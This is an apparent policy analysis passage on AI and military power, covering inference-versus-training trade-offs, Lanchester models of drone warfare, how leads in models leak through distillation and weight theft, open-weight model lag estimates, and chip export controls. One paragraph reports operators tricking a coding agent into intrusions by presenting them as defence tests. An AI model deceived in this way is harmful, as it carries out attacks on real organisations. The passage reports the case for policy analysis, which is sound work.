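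Newer models solved more tasks that older ones had hardly ever solved, and solved them more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens. In terms of the simple model, better training mostly raised p, often from near zero. Newer models also gained less from splitting their tokens among ten short attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse that way than in one long attempt. That test used only twelve problems, but the gain from splitting shrank on all five tests in the comparison. As models get better, the advantage may shift from running many agents to letting a few good ones work for a long time, which still takes a lot of deployment compute.

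### Exchanging inference for training

AISI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra inference makes up for a weaker model. They use the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. At 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours for the current best models and about 40 minutes for a slightly earlier model. At 50 million tokens, the horizons were 14 hours and 4 hours.

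The earlier model with 50 million tokens therefore handled longer tasks than the better model with 2.5 million. If the earlier model's horizon grew steadily between those two limits, it matched the better model's at about 16 million tokens, or six times as many. But the side with the better model can use more tokens too. The better model's horizon was three times as long when both had 2.5 million tokens, and three and a half times as long when both had 50 million.

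In this one field, giving a model twenty times as many tokens per task was equivalent to about a year of progress in models. AISI had estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months when the allowance stays at 2.5 million tokens. Raising the allowance twentyfold multiplied the horizons of these two models by six and by seven, which is a little under three doublings, or 12 to 13 months. This conversion is rough because human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty and AISI had few tasks longer than eight hours.

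Twenty times the inference was worth a year's improvement in models, which comes from both larger training runs and better methods. The compute in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so that much inference was worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute, and probably more. Caputo described developers substituting inference for training in 2025, when they turned to models that reason at length because further pre-training had given disappointing results.

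The two kinds of spending differ in an important way, since a state pays for a training run once and pays for extra tokens on every task. The hypothetical model from earlier took 10^26 operations to train and uses 4×10^11 operations per token. A run five times as large costs another 4×10^26 operations. Raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens costs 1.9×10^19 operations per task. The larger run becomes the cheaper choice after about 20 million tasks:

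**4×10^26 ÷ 1.9×10^19 ≈ 21 million tasks**

The break-even point would be much higher if agents reused most of their stored results, or if the larger run produced a model that needed more operations per token. It would be several times lower if chips generated tokens at a quarter of their training efficiency.

A military cyber command probably doesn't have 20 million difficult targets a year, so it would do better to take an existing model and spend heavily on running it. A company with hundreds of millions of customers passes 20 million tasks quickly, which is one reason companies keep training new models. The calculation applies only to tasks that the weaker model can do given enough tokens. A state that needs abilities no existing model has must train, copy or steal a better one.

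### Numbers against quality in the air

Soldiers asked whether numbers can make up for quality long before there was AI. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described attrition with equations that military analysts still use. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the best-known result for two forces that shoot at targets they can see. R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and r and g are the numbers of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys in a given time:

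**dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR**

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. The side whose effectiveness times the square of its numbers is larger wins, which gives the square law its name. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins because 2² is greater than 3 × 1², and half its force survives.

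Lanchester also described combat in which doubling the number of soldiers only doubles a force's strength. In hand-to-hand fighting, extra soldiers wait behind the front rank. When guns fire blindly into an area, a larger force puts more targets into it. In both cases rR − gG stays constant, and green wins MacKay's example by 3 to 2. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, links the change from doubling to quadrupling with the arrival of machine guns and modern artillery.

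*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, applied the square law to uncrewed aircraft. It started with the German Me 262 of 1944, the first operational jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs were enough to beat it, because three squared is nine. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND researchers suspected that a nine-to-one advantage in lethality is about the largest anyone could hope for against a capable opponent.

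They then imagined 300 excellent autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. If each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and about 300 of them survive. RAND estimated that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. If each of the 300 fighters cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about a third less in total. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more to win. The researchers thought AI could end that, since autonomous aircraft need no pilots or cockpits and can sit in storage for years like missiles.

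The result depends heavily on all the drones being able to fight at once. If the fighters can engage them in three separate groups of about 317, then under the same equations the fighters destroy every drone and keep about 238 of their own aircraft. If the fighters can shoot from beyond the drones' range, the drones' effectiveness is zero and their numbers don't matter. Under the linear law, the drones would need to number more than 2,700 to win, but the money spent on 300 fighters would buy only about 1,400. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds that Lanchester's equations leave out reinforcements, weather, mistakes, faulty equipment and luck.

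The RAND numbers show that a large, cheap force can beat a small, excellent one, but not how often it will. For air combat with long-range missiles, the case in which the better aircraft shoots first seems a serious worry. The report's conclusion is also mostly about factories. More data-centre chips would not build the 950 drones, and simple drones can steer themselves with small onboard modules. A state that accepted the argument in full would spend more on drone production before adding to its fleet of agents.

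### Attrition among agents

Lanchester's square law, under which a force ten times as large is a hundred times as strong, doesn't apply to AI agents that do planning. The strength grows with the square of the numbers because each force destroys the other's shooters, but planning agents don't destroy the enemy's planning agents, and a headquarters that produces ten times as many plans still carries out only one of them.

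How much the extra plans help depends on how varied they are. Suppose the quality of a model's plans follows a bell curve and the headquarters can always recognise the best one. The best of 10 plans is then, on average, 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Going from 10 plans to 100 helps about as much as switching to a model whose typical plan is one standard deviation better, and going from 100 to 1,000 helps less. The thousands of wargames that Jensen and Strohmeyer want for their AI-assisted staffs would run into these diminishing returns even if the staffs could always pick out the best result.

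A large fleet of agents is very well suited to reading intercepted messages, because each message is a separate job and twice as many agents can read twice as many. Combining the reports into one picture is much harder. Ten reports of moving vehicles might describe ten vehicles, one vehicle seen ten times, or anything in between, so there are about 116,000 ways to group them. Twenty reports can be grouped in more than 50 trillion ways. Software immediately discards most of these groupings because the times or places don't fit, but an enemy who uses decoys and fake radio traffic can make more of them fit.

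The RAND researchers emphasized this limit, arguing that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time and that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. They expected armies to use AI to hide, with programs that direct decoys and time movements to avoid satellites. They also expected senior commanders to keep setting goals and leaving the details to local units, because each level knows things the other doesn't. More computing power at headquarters helps little when only soldiers in a trench with no radio link have the missing information.

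*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents in cyber operations by setting attackers against simulated networks, some of which had AI defenders. On networks that didn't respond, the attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time. Model quality mattered most, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was far ahead of the other models on every platform. When the same model defended a simulated military intelligence network, the attackers took none of its 15 computers in 48 minutes. On a company network, the defender tripled the time before the first break-in and reduced the number of computers lost by 45%. The experiments compared models but did not test large fleets against small ones, so they are better evidence that model quality matters than that the number of agents doesn't.

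Attackers and defenders also use large numbers of agents differently. An attacker needs only one way in, so it can send many agents against many targets and follow up the attacks that succeed. A defender can use its agents to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. The RAND researchers thought AI might favour defenders in the long run if it leads people to write software with fewer flaws, but they warned that the defenders' own AI systems would become new targets.

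### Looking further ahead than the enemy

The best reason to think that a few stronger agents beat many weaker ones at planning is Pruet and colleagues' argument about traps, which are moves that do their harm only several decisions later. Looking further ahead doesn't help until it reaches the depth of the trap, and then it helps a great deal.

How far ahead a planner can look grows only slowly with compute. If it considers ten options at every decision, it has to examine 100 million sequences to look eight decisions ahead, and each further decision multiplies the work by ten. Ten times as many agents can therefore look one decision further, and a hundred times as many can look two. A better model can recognise most options as hopeless and skip them. If it correctly narrows ten options to three, examining 100 million sequences is enough to look sixteen decisions ahead. The weaker model would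 need about 100 million times as much compute to look that far.

This favours the better model much more strongly than the evidence on hacking does, but it depends on how predictable war is. Pruet and colleagues count only the depth to which a system can evaluate consequences *reliably*, allowing for noise. If a planner predicts each enemy move correctly 90% of the time, it will get ten moves in a row right about a third of the time, and sixteen in a row less than a fifth of the time. Unlike a chess program, a headquarters can't calculate exactly what each move will do. In a real campaign, errors about the enemy may limit planning depth long before computing power does, and then better intelligence helps more than a better model or more agents.

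Traps could become common if planners merely believe that their opponents are short-sighted. Suppose a planner gains 10 units if the enemy falls into a trap and loses 2 if the enemy sees it and declines. Setting the trap pays off on average if the enemy has more than a one in six chance of falling for it. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make such traps easier to set, so states might set more of them without meaning to escalate. A state with a weaker model could protect itself by choosing simple plans with few ways to go wrong, though it would give up some good options.

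### Military tasks from numbers to quality

The table runs from tasks where the number of agents matters most to tasks where their quality does. Tests at least partly support the rows on hacking and software. The rows on planning and warning are based on reasoning, because nobody has published a trial of many weak agents against fewer strong ones for either task.

| Task | What counts more | Main reason |
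|---|---|---|
| Attacking with cheap drones that can all reach the enemy at once | Numbers, of drones more than of agents | Under the square law, a force three times as large offsets a ninefold advantage in quality |
| Translating and sorting intercepted messages | Numbers | Each message is a separate job, and one mistake does little harm |
| Finding flaws in one's own software | Numbers, above a minimum quality | A test shows whether a flaw is real, and failed attempts cost only tokens |
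| Breaking into any of many ordinary networks | Numbers, above a minimum quality | The attacker can keep whichever attempts succeed |
| Designing weapons and experiments | Both | Simulations take many agents, but choosing what to simulate takes judgement |
| Combining sensor reports when the enemy uses decoys | Quality, and better sensors | The possible explanations multiply faster than computing can grow |
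| Breaking into one well-defended network | Quality | Long chains of steps defeat weak models, and failures alert the defender |
| Planning a campaign or a deception | Quality | Nobody can test the plan in advance, and extra depth costs far more computing |
| Deciding whether a warning of attack is real | Quality | There is one decision and no second attempt |

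## Whether a lead in models lasts as long as a lead in chips

A better model helps most with planning a campaign or breaking into a well-defended network, but the advantage lasts only until the rival has an equally good model. A rival can copy both the file of numbers that makes up a model and the method that produced it, but chips have to be made in a factory. A lead in chips should therefore last longer than a lead in models, and there are now enough figures to estimate how much longer.

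### How a lead in models leaks

Published research is the most open channel. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI laboratories, by contrast, publish their training methods in detail, and the chips are on general sale. The number of AI papers on the main preprint server rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. Dotterrer concludes that rivals can now copy a breakthrough in "months or even weeks".

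In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) goes further and argues that large-scale pre-training gives no durable lead. His main evidence is that DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for under $6 million, when Amodei had projected that frontier runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The comparison is unfair because DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments that take most of a developer's compute. Grogan's stronger point is that DeepSeek published its main efficiency methods, so any laboratory could use them.

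A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives away the finished product as well as the recipe, and nobody can withdraw it.

Distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability without having its weights. The copier sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Buying 100 billion tokens of output at $10 per million would cost $1 million. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. For the hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters, training on those tokens would take about 1.2×10^23 operations, roughly an eight-hundredth of a training run of 10^26. The copier must first pre-train a decent model of its own.

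In May 2026 Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models, and called it industrial espionage. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The White House science office issued a memo on it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door", and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. Anthropic does not include a reply from any company it accuses. Chinese officials and state media have responded to Amodei's wider proposals by attacking his motives, which doesn't settle whether the charge is true.

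Outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, to be "somewhat distilled". He thought its pre-training was further behind the frontier than its later training, a pattern that distillation would produce. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might also explain why the model was weak at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. One plausible reason is that American companies block many requests for working exploits, so a developer copying their models collects few examples. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow the copying of some of the abilities that matter most to an armed force.

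A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each and fit on one ordinary hard drive. The clearest public case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023. Dotterrer reports that outside developers produced improved versions within weeks. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence that such theft is rare.

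A rival can also use a model that it hasn't copied. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, and attributed the group to the Chinese state. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the operators tricked the model by presenting the attacks as tests of defences, and the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

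American restrictions on access to models hinder both renting and distilling them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. According to Lawfare, they returned on 1 July. While they were withdrawn, outsiders could neither rent nor distil them.

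Such a rule does not affect weights that people have already downloaded. The White House's new voluntary review of frontier models also leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on foreign models to keep open-weight models as a hedge. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions may push some users toward Chinese developers.

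### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago a closed American model was as good as a given Chinese or open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index designed for comparing models over time, and Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has assessed several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 (covered in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (in findings CAISI published itself). CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking and related skills.

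| Source | Model | When and what | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 | April 2026, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
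| Barry | GLM-5.3 | October 2026, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026, overall | 3 months |

Some of the spread comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. If a new leading open model arrived every 100 days, about the interval between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each one started 64 days behind, the average lag would be 114 days, close to Epoch AI's figure of four months.

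The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model towards public questions, deliberately or not. Stewart reports that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work.

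After Kimi K3 came out, some analysts thought the gap had nearly vanished. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The later measurements support Mowshowitz, who estimated that the model was at least four months behind and guessed six.

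These comparisons all start from a model's public release. American laboratories may have had equally good models in private for some time before that, as Raschka notes. A government with access to unreleased models could have a longer lead than the table shows, although Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models.

### Locking in a lead

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China's access to American chips and its use of distillation, which Anthropic blames for how close China is. Dotterrer's much shorter estimate, of months or weeks, probably describes ideas better than finished models. A laboratory can read about a new method within days, but it then has to run experiments, gather data and train a model. The measured lag of three to eight months presumably reflects that work.

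Nobody has tried the tighter controls that Anthropic wants, so the current gap doesn't disprove its forecast. But its proposals would not restrict published research or American open-weight models. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model Raschka found to be 175 days behind the frontier. While American companies keep releasing models like that, a Chinese ministry can run one about half a year behind the frontier, even if smuggling and distillation stop. A 12-month lead would also require American developers to hold back their open models for longer.

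A lag of a given number of months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a rival four to seven months behind can manage tasks between about a half and a third as long as the leader's, and a rival 12 to 24 months behind can manage tasks between a sixth and a thirty-fourth as long. If AI research speeds up and the doubling time drops to two months, a rival six months behind could manage tasks only an eighth as long. Anthropic could then get much of the advantage it wants without a longer lead.

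### Matching Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model that found so many flaws in Firefox, is a useful test of how long a lead in models lasts because it made a large jump on a known date. Another American company, OpenAI, followed almost immediately with GPT-5.5. Both models are from April 2026, and AISI reports that they showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing.

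Chinese developers matched some of Mythos's hacking ability within two months. By late June, security researchers rated GLM-5.2 level with Mythos on some bug-finding tasks, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which repeats a Wall Street Journal report. Chinese developers progressed more slowly on the later stages of an attack.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of tests that the British and American government institutes ran on Kimi K3 in July. One test supplied 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned about 20 of them into full control over what the program runs, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest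 American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two best models completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders and the institutes gave the models initial access, so a real attack would be harder.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat newer American models at finding known flaws. Stewart reports that in October it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, although some scores rest on only a few tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available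 model.

Six months after Mythos Preview appeared, the best open-weight model was still slightly short of it, while the leading American models had by then reached 171. The ability to chain flaws into a complete attack, which made Mythos Preview strategically interesting, took longer to spread than the ability to find bugs.

### How quickly a lead in chips decays

Unlike models, chips can't leak, but they do become outdated. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that developers have used recent generations of chips for frontier training for about four years on average. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three, so IFP expects the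 four-year average to fall.

Chips probably stay useful longer for inference than for training. IFP calculated that the H200, the best Hopper chip, gives about 70% as much training performance per dollar as a newer Blackwell chip. For many inference jobs the two are nearly equal, although Blackwell can be up to five times better at the work that suits it best.

An old chip is also cheap to keep running. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, which costs around $1,000 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A replacement costs tens of thousands of dollars. An owner with spare power has little reason to switch off an old chip, but one short of power might replace it sooner, because newer chips do more computation per kilowatt.

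A stock of chips loses value mainly because everyone else keeps buying more. If the world's total stock doubles every nine months, as Stewart reported that new capacity does, a stock that doesn't grow falls to about 40% of its original share of the total after one year, 16% after two and 2.5% after four. Its chips can still be good enough for frontier training when the stock has become small by comparison.

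This allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of lead. Suppose a country has seven times as many chips as its rival, about the American ratio to China, and stops buying. If the rival's stock doubles every nine months, it catches up after about 25 months:

**9 months × log₂(7) ≈ 25 months**

By the estimates above, a country that stopped improving its models would lose its lead in roughly three to eight months. The chip lead would therefore last three to eight times as long, and longer still if the rival could not get chips at the global rate. Neither country has stopped buying chips or training models, so these figures measure how hard each lead is to keep.

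Better software, by contrast, makes an old stock of chips more valuable in absolute terms. Dotterrer estimates that a given level of performance needs about a third as much compute each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a ministry that bought no chips for two years could run about nine times as many agents of the same quality as before. It would be much better off if its job is to read a fixed number of intercepted messages, but worse off if its job is to outdo a rival that has the same software and is buying new chips.

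Small states gain the most when a lead in models fades quickly. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. A lead in chips therefore can't keep a given ability from a poor state for long, but it does limit how many copies of a model that state can run.

### What a leaked model is worth to each side

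If models leak faster than chips age, both sides will often run models of similar quality, and the side with more chips can run more copies. In AISI's hacking tests, using twenty times as many tokens per task had about the same effect as a year of progress in models. At that rate, four to seven months of progress is equivalent to using roughly 2.6 to 5.4 times as many tokens.

Suppose the United States and China used all their chips for hacking, and the United States had seven times as many chips and a model four to seven months ahead. China would have to use 2.6 to 5.4 times as many tokens per task to succeed as often, so it could attempt between an eighteenth and a thirty-eighth as many tasks. If it stole the American model, it could attempt a seventh as many. Further thefts could not raise that share, because China would still have only a seventh as many chips.

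A country with more chips also benefits when its rival publishes a model's weights. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on Chinese compute, but Americans could run about seven times as many copies of it as Chinese users could. A country with more chips can also use more compute per copy, which can help each copy complete longer tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when researchers gave an OpenAI model up to 10 million tokens to retry tasks it had failed, the length of the tasks it could complete half the time rose from about 3 hours of expert work to more than 10.

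Extra chips help little, however, when a task is cheap and there are few targets. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases this way for about $1,000 each. At that price, a million dollars would buy a thousand attacks, probably more than most spy agencies could use at one time. For such tasks, a model that leaks to a small state may be almost as useful there as in the United States.

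### Using a short lead in cyber conflict

Danzig's point that a short lead can be critical applies especially to attackers, because hidden access to a network gained during the lead may last after the rival has an equally good model. Beijing seems to take this possibility seriously. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

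A shorter lag also gives defenders less time to repair their systems before attackers have a comparable model, a concern AISI raises in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Attackers' gains look modest so far. Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-run campaigns observed to date exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also cite a British finding that the models' attacks are noisy and fairly easy to detect.

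A country also needs chips to use a short lead in models. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a country with a six-month lead has to use the chips it already has. Because of a shortage of chips on American secret networks in the spring of 2026, spy agencies could not use the newest models until part of those models' brief advantage had passed.

### Chinese developers that hold models back

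If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, that would close off one of the main ways that capabilities spread. Anthropic wrote in May that the laboratories seemed to be moving in that direction. Axios reported in August that Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but by late October Irregular described it as openly available.

Moonshot, by contrast, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after the model's release. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported a similar plan for the successor, and Moonshot published those weights by its planned date of 4 November. The world's most capable open-weight model was therefore a Chinese one that anyone could download about two weeks after its release. Z.ai's delay suggests a compromise in which developers hold back models with strong hacking skills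 for a couple of months.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing their model weights, it would matter less to the United States than to other countries, since American companies already have better models. It would also matter little to the PLA, which could presumably still get models from Chinese companies. It would most hurt states that can't train a frontier model and don't want to depend on American permission. Outsiders would also find it harder to measure China's progress, because its open-weight models would no longer show how good its best models were.

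## Which chip specifications limit training and which limit inference

Rivals can copy a model, but they have to buy or make their own chips, so American controls on China concentrate on chips. The rules cover chips based on specifications such as arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) or the speed of links to other chips. Training and inference depend on these in different proportions, so the choice of specification affects whether a rule mostly slows a rival's work on new models or mostly limits how much AI it can deploy.

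### What each kind of work needs

During training, a chip reads a block of parameters and uses it on thousands of tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every number it fetches from memory. IFP treats arithmetic speed as the usual limit on training and memory bandwidth as the usual limit on inference.

Training also depends on the speed of the links between chips, because the chips have to exchange results before each step of a large run can finish. If chips with links of 900 gigabytes a second spend 10% of each step waiting for one another, slowing the links to 400 gigabytes a second would make the waiting 2.25 times as long and the whole step about 12% longer. If waiting originally took up 30% of the step, the step would take about 37% longer. Good engineers can avoid some of this delay by having chips calculate while the data travels.

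Arithmetic speed also limits how fast a chip processes a prompt, but memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates a response, because the chip must reread the active parameters and its stored results for every token. Somala estimates that chips achieve about 10% of their rated arithmetic speed when generating responses and 30% to 50% in training.

Memory size matters too, since the parameters and the stored results have to fit. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, fills 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each. It also stores about a third of a megabyte for every token of text, or 2.6 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can therefore hold the model and the stored results for three such texts, while a chip with 96 gigabytes can hold the model and the results for nine.

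### Nvidia's H100 and H20

Nvidia's H100 and H20 have different memory sizes but both belong to its Hopper generation. Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy an export rule that limited arithmetic speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H20 performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,400. But the H20 reads its memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second against about 3.4 for the H100.

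If a chip writes for one user and has to read 70 gigabytes for every token, its speed can't exceed a simple ceiling:

**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token**

That gives about 48 tokens a second for the H100 and 57 for the H20. The H20 generates tokens about a fifth faster despite having less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. Somala also reports a 20% advantage for the H20, so memory bandwidth alone seems to explain the difference.

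Operators normally serve many users at once, though, so reading the parameters adds almost no time per user, but the chip must still read each user's own stored results. The table gives the ceilings per chip for Llama 3 70B, assuming that chips reach their full rated speeds, which they never do in practice.

| Work | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second | What limits the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
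| Writing for one user | 48 | 57 | Memory bandwidth |
| Writing for very many users, 8,000 tokens of text each | 1,280 | 1,530 | Memory bandwidth |
| Writing for very many users, 1,000 tokens each | 10,200 | 2,100 | Arithmetic speed |
| Reading new text | 14,100 | 2,100 | Arithmetic speed |

On these figures, the H20 generates text faster than the H100 once each user's text is longer than about 4,800 tokens. The crossover is probably nearer 10,000 tokens, because the H20 would have to run close to its rated arithmetic speed to reach its maximum output speed. For short chats, the H100 is almost five times as fast.

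Agents work with long texts, which suits the H20, but they also read a lot, which doesn't. For an agent with 25,000 tokens in its context that reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, an H100 is about 3.3 times as fast as an H20 if the chips process everything afresh. If they reuse stored results for 95% of the reading, as in the coding-agent benchmark described earlier, the two chips' speeds are within about 5% of each other. The H20's suitability for agents therefore depends largely on how well the operator manages stored results.

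Military tasks divide in the same way. In the earlier example, reading 100 million intercepted messages a day took 700 to 1,500 H100s. Because almost all of that text is new, the same job would take roughly 4,700 to 10,000 H20s. A hacking agent that returns to the same files for hours would lose much less performance on H20s.

### How American rules have measured chips

The table lists the four Hopper chips that matter most in the history of the export controls. They have much the same processor, but Nvidia varied the rest of the design.

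| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Memory | Link speed | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 TB/s | 80 GB | 900 GB/s | Barred from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 TB/s | 80 GB | 400 GB/s | Legal until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 TB/s | 96 GB | 900 GB/s | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB | 900 GB/s | By licence, case by case, from January 2026 |

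The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the links without reducing arithmetic performance. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and used software to get around the slower links. The rule therefore made training somewhat less efficient but had almost no effect on inference, at least for models small enough to run on a few chips.

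A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, closed that gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a criterion and covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a buyer could have replaced one big chip with several small ones. Cutting an H100 into quarters would reduce the TPP of each piece to about 4,000, but the density would stay at about 19. The rule covered chips with a density of 5.92 or more if their TPP was at least 1,600. A second, looser tier began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2.

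The H20 falls just below the thresholds of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The thresholds no longer covered link speed, so Nvidia could give the chip the full 900 gigabytes a second. They did not cover memory either, so it could have more and faster memory than the banned H100.

The bureau's focus on training explains the omission. It was worried about chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had already controlled, so it wrote the new thresholds to catch chips useful for training. Yet the military dangers it listed, including automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks, arise when an army runs a model. The bureau seems to have assumed that a country unable to train such models wouldn't have them to run. Chinese open-weight models have since made that a poor assumption. The 2023 rule made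 it more expensive to train models and process their input, but had little effect on the cost of generating output.

A fixed limit on arithmetic speed also restricts training more as time passes. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, a new chip has about seven times the arithmetic speed of one four years older, but only a little over twice the memory bandwidth.

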